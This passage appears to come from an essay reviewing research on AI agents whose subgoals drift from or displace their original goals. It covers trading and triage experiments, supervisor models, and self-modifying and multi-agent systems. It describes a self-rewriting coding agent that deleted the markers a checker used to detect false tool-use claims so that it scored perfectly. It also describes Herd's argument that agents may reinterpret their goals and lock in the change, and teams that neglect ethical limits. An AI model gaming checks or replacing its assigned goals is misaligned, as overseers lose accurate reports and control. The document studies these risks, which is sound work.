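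Most of the newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play the temporary phase and ten more steps, during which it failed to switch properly. They then gave its whole record to a newer model. After a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 reliably removed all the drift within ten steps. The others correctly put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited, even though the prompt explicitly told them to use the entire budget, including stocks they already held.

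So these agents made new decisions according to the main goal but left the old allocation in place. In the running example, the AI would start no new languages after being told they are useless, but would never free the memory and computing time it had already set aside for them. Asking the AI about its goals would not reveal this problem, but the check described earlier, having it allocate its resources from scratch, would.

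This is some of the best evidence for a subgoal that outlasts its purpose, but unclear instructions explain part of the drift. In a related test, GPT-5-mini corrected all of the drift when the prompt mentioned existing holdings, but left some uncorrected when the prompt was vaguer. The task also matters. When the agents sorted emergency room patients, most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

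Inheritance is a particular concern for a self-improving AI because each version may start with the records and memories of the one before. A better successor might keep the language habit if its memory held a year of language lessons. However, the models in these tests are at least a year old, and they did much better than the previous generation. If that trend has continued, current models would probably pass both tests. This would be evidence against the claim that any capable mind must fail to return to its original goal after pursuing a subgoal, at least when someone has written down the subgoal's purpose.

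### Drift within a single task

Agents can also get stuck on a subgoal for minutes rather than months. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In the paper's example, an agent has to identify an actress and then find out something about her. Its first search, about a film, identifies her, but the agent then runs three more searches about the same film.

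A second model is trained to watch the first and step in when it drifts. A quick check estimates how much an intervention would change the outcome, and the second model writes advice, which takes longer, only when the estimate is promising. This check is close to the kind of low-effort trigger that Cariani proposed. With about one intervention per task, the average score on seven sets of questions rose from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100.

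The gain doesn't prove that the agent had been drifting. The supervisor was a stronger model than the one it supervised, so its advice might have helped a focused agent as well. If the main problem had been pointless searching, we would expect the agent to take far fewer steps, but the number fell only from 6.4 to 6.2. The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit the drifting explanation better, because its score rose by nearly 16 points while its steps fell from 11.8 to 9.4.

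The opposite failure is to give up a plan too easily. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) built an agent for puzzle games in which ordinary code stores the plan and a language model consults it. In one of the games, the agent never abandoned its plan when it had this store, but without it the agent departed on every measured step from the plan it would have made. The result is modest, because an agent with no stored plan can hardly be expected to follow one, and none of the 52 runs completed a level.

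Designers will probably keep giving agents a store of subgoals, because an agent that has to work for hundreds of steps needs something to hold it to them. But if the store keeps a subgoal without the reason for it, the subgoal can more easily displace the goal it was meant to serve.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) offers some evidence that language models treat instrumental behaviour as a means rather than an end. It covers seven tasks at a computer terminal, with matched versions that vary conditions such as how useful an unwanted instrumental behaviour would be. Agents seldom engaged in the behaviour, and whether they did depended on how useful it was. Yudkowsky's account would predict this, whereas an agent with an alienated subgoal would continue the behaviour even when it was useless. But the agents may have realised they were being tested, and the tasks were short and involved no long-term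 memory, while alienation in the running example builds up in memory over months.

### Asking what a subgoal was for

All of these agents would do better if they regularly checked why they were pursuing a subgoal. Seth Herd, who also worked on *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, thinks that capable language-model agents will do this by default, and that this could be dangerous. SuperClaude, the imaginary agent that finishes sorting reviews and traces its steps back to the user's request, is based on this argument.

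In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd points out that SuperClaude can also examine why it is following the user's request. The request differs from the agent's own subgoals only in being labeled the top-level goal, and on inspection it looks like another means to something else. The agent has good reason to find out what that is, since it might otherwise be working on the wrong thing. But nobody wrote down a language model's real top-level goal. It exists only as tendencies left by training, which the agent has to interpret.

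The agent might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, or that being harmless matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. The habit that clears away leftover subgoals could therefore lead the agent to replace its main goal, which is the most serious of the three cases. If the language AI asked why it should become more intelligent, it might answer that its training had mostly rewarded language lessons, so languages must have been the goal.

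Herd himself raises most of the following objections. An agent with kind dispositions may choose kind goals however long it reflects, as people usually do. It may decide that it isn't very goal-directed, or that it has no reason to question requests. Its training on long tasks rewards it for sticking to whatever goal the user sets. Developers can also monitor its reasoning and interrupt it.

Herd expects these factors to help for a while but doubts they will last forever. Training on tasks teaches an agent to pursue almost any goal for a few hours, not to keep one goal permanently. Rare events also become likely given enough chances. If an agent questions a user's request only once in 100,000 tasks, its copies will do so about ten times in a million tasks. Most of those episodes would presumably be harmless, and they would have no lasting effect unless the agent could remember its conclusions.

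The companion essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* discusses memory. An agent that can learn on the job is much more useful, so developers have a strong incentive to build one. But a new belief can change what a goal means in practice. For example, an agent that has learned to be helpful to people will act differently if it comes to believe that some animals or AIs are people. This is the representation drift described earlier, and it is hard to prevent because the same memory stores both harmful and useful conclusions.

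Reflection might also make a change permanent. Once an agent realises that its goals compete for time, it has a reason to decide which matters most and to protect that choice from its later self. Herd once hoped this would preserve good goals, but he now thinks an agent is more likely to reinterpret its goals first and then protect the new interpretation. When he tried the question on Claude Opus 4.1, the model came up with the idea of binding its future self on its own.

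There was little evidence for this in September 2025. Herd found only one study that came close to testing it, which looked at whether models of the GPT-4 generation moved sensibly from subgoals to parent goals. Menon's results are relevant to the first half of Herd's argument. Newer models usually notice when a temporary goal has served its purpose, but some still kept their old stocks after noticing. As for the second half, nobody in these trading experiments saw an agent use reasoning to replace the goal in its prompt with a new one of its own.

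### Systems that rewrite themselves

The closest match to the running example is a program that improves its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, keeps a collection of coding agents. It repeatedly picks one, has it rewrite its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Its scores improved a great deal, and the improvements carried over to other language models and programming languages.

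In a separate trial, the researchers used the same process to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. They added markers that let a checking program detect such claims. One version removed the markers, against its instructions, so the checker found nothing wrong and the version earned a perfect score.

This shows how quickly self-modification can expose a gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. Whether it shows alienation depends on whose goal we consider. The researchers wanted honest reports and used the score as a means of getting them, but the process selected only for the score. It had no parent goal for the score to displace, so specification gaming is the better description. It would have been alienation if the agent itself had adopted the score as a sign of honesty and kept raising it after learning that a higher score no longer meant more honest reports.

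*Your Agent May Misevolve*, also from 2025, looks for harmful changes in the models, memory, tools and working procedures of agents that learn from their own experience. In one example, a customer-service agent remembers that refunds led to high ratings and starts to offer them to customers who haven't asked. The agent now puts refunds ahead of solving customers' problems, which they were meant to help with, so this is a plausible example of a subgoal outranking its parent goal. The change came about through ordinary use, without anyone attacking the agent or telling it to change.

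The agent might simply be mistaken. If it believes that refunds serve customers best because its memory contains little except refunds and high ratings, its subgoal is ill-chosen and better information would fix it. Someone could test this by showing the agent that unrequested refunds harm the business and solve nothing, then checking whether it stops issuing them. The same researchers found that some models became less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on their own output. This was a weakening of a trained restraint, with no subgoal taking its place.

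In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) expects this kind of gap to limit self-improvement in general. He imagines an AI that improves itself inside a data centre by raising its scores on benchmarks, standard tests of ability. He predicts that it would seem to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at the tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

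Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most work they have nothing to practise on. The internet holds plenty of advice about running a company but hardly any record of the task being done. Programming is an exception because the code available online is the work itself. He says more efficient learning wouldn't help where there are no data, and neither would simulation, because some facts, such as what customers will prefer, don't exist until people make their choices. He also doubts that an isolated AI could invent a perfect method of learning on the job, since it would need varied real problems to tell a good method from a bad one.

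As evidence that scores can rise without real improvement, Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept. That alone doesn't show that rising scores are empty. If a system goes from 40 accepted solutions to 80 and maintainers would reject half each time, its good solutions have doubled from 20 to 40, even though both scores are too high. The rise would be empty only if the number of good solutions stayed at 20, which would mean that the share of bad ones had risen from a half to three quarters. Reed believes this can happen, but one rejection rate isn't enough to show it.

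Mathematics is also an awkward case for Reed, because a proof checker can tell a valid proof from an invalid one without contact with the outside world. An AI that tested its intelligence partly by proving new theorems would have a measure that extra vocabulary couldn't inflate. His argument works better for the parts of intelligence that no program can check, and Goertzel's definition includes many of these.

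If Reed is right, the AI in the running example could become alienated without caring about languages. It would adopt benchmarks to track its intelligence and end up pursuing high scores as its goal. An AI whose designers told it to maximise benchmarks would behave the same way from the start, and an observer could tell the two apart only from a record of how each acquired its goal.

### Teaching a model another language

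Engineers have tried something like the running example. They often adapt a language model to a new language by continuing its training on text in that language. In 2025, Ahmed Elhady, Eneko Agirre and Mikel Artetxe studied what happens to the model's other abilities if the new text includes no English, the language of most of its original training.

The model learned to predict text in the new language equally well with or without English in its training data. But without English, it soon lost much of its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which many other skills depend on. As a result, it did worse on practical tasks, even in the new language. Mixing in some English prevented most of the damage, even when the English was included only at the start of training. Averaging the model's weights over time, so that they changed more gradually, also prevented most of it.

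This closely matches one part of the running example. An observer who looked only at how well the model predicted the new language would have seen steady progress while a more general ability declined. An AI that chooses its own training could miss the same kind of harm, because the usual measure of success at language learning didn't show the harm until later.

This is still a case of lost skill, but it fits none of the three kinds of alienation. The engineers chose the text, and training on it changed weights that the older ability relied on. The model didn't decide to study Basque, allocate time to it or refuse to stop. The remedy confirms this, since changing the training mixture was enough, without changing what the model wanted. An alienated AI, by contrast, might know that adding English text would protect its reasoning and leave it out anyway because it would slow its progress in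 Basque.

### Subgoals given to other agents

A large AI system may assign its subgoals to separate agents, each of which can do its own job well at the expense of the whole. Shen and colleagues, who built the steering model, describe a team in which some agents search for answers and another verifies them. The verifier keeps rejecting correct answers because its job is to accept only those that are beyond doubt. This is the same problem as that of the stair-builder in *Embedded Agency*, but in a working system. Because the verifier holds the subgoal and the team holds the main goal, the subgoal can override the main goal without any agent's goal changing. A simpler explanation is that the verifier is bad at recognising correct answers.

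Supervision helped these teams only when the supervisor was good at it. An untrained supervisor that reviewed every exchange lowered the average score by about 7 points and raised the number of steps per task from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the same supervisor raised the score by about 5 points, and the teams took 11.9 steps per task. In the ten-week example, the only drawback of frequent reviews was the time they took, but here bad reviews also made the results worse.

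Teams can also neglect goals that nobody is specifically responsible for. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks, including work for an imaginary consultancy. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at staying within ethical limits. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) traces much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Social psychologists have studied this tendency in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than agents working alone and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

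Every agent had learned to respect safety as a standard, but the team still fell short of it because each agent assumed that someone else was keeping watch. This isn't alienation either, because no subgoal had to grow stronger. An observer who saw only the finished work might not be able to tell this failure from alienation.

The remedies are still useful for alienation. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for everyone, but group discussion and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. A self-improving AI made of many modules could likewise assign one module to check whether language study still makes the whole system more intelligent, since the check may never happen if it is optional for every module.
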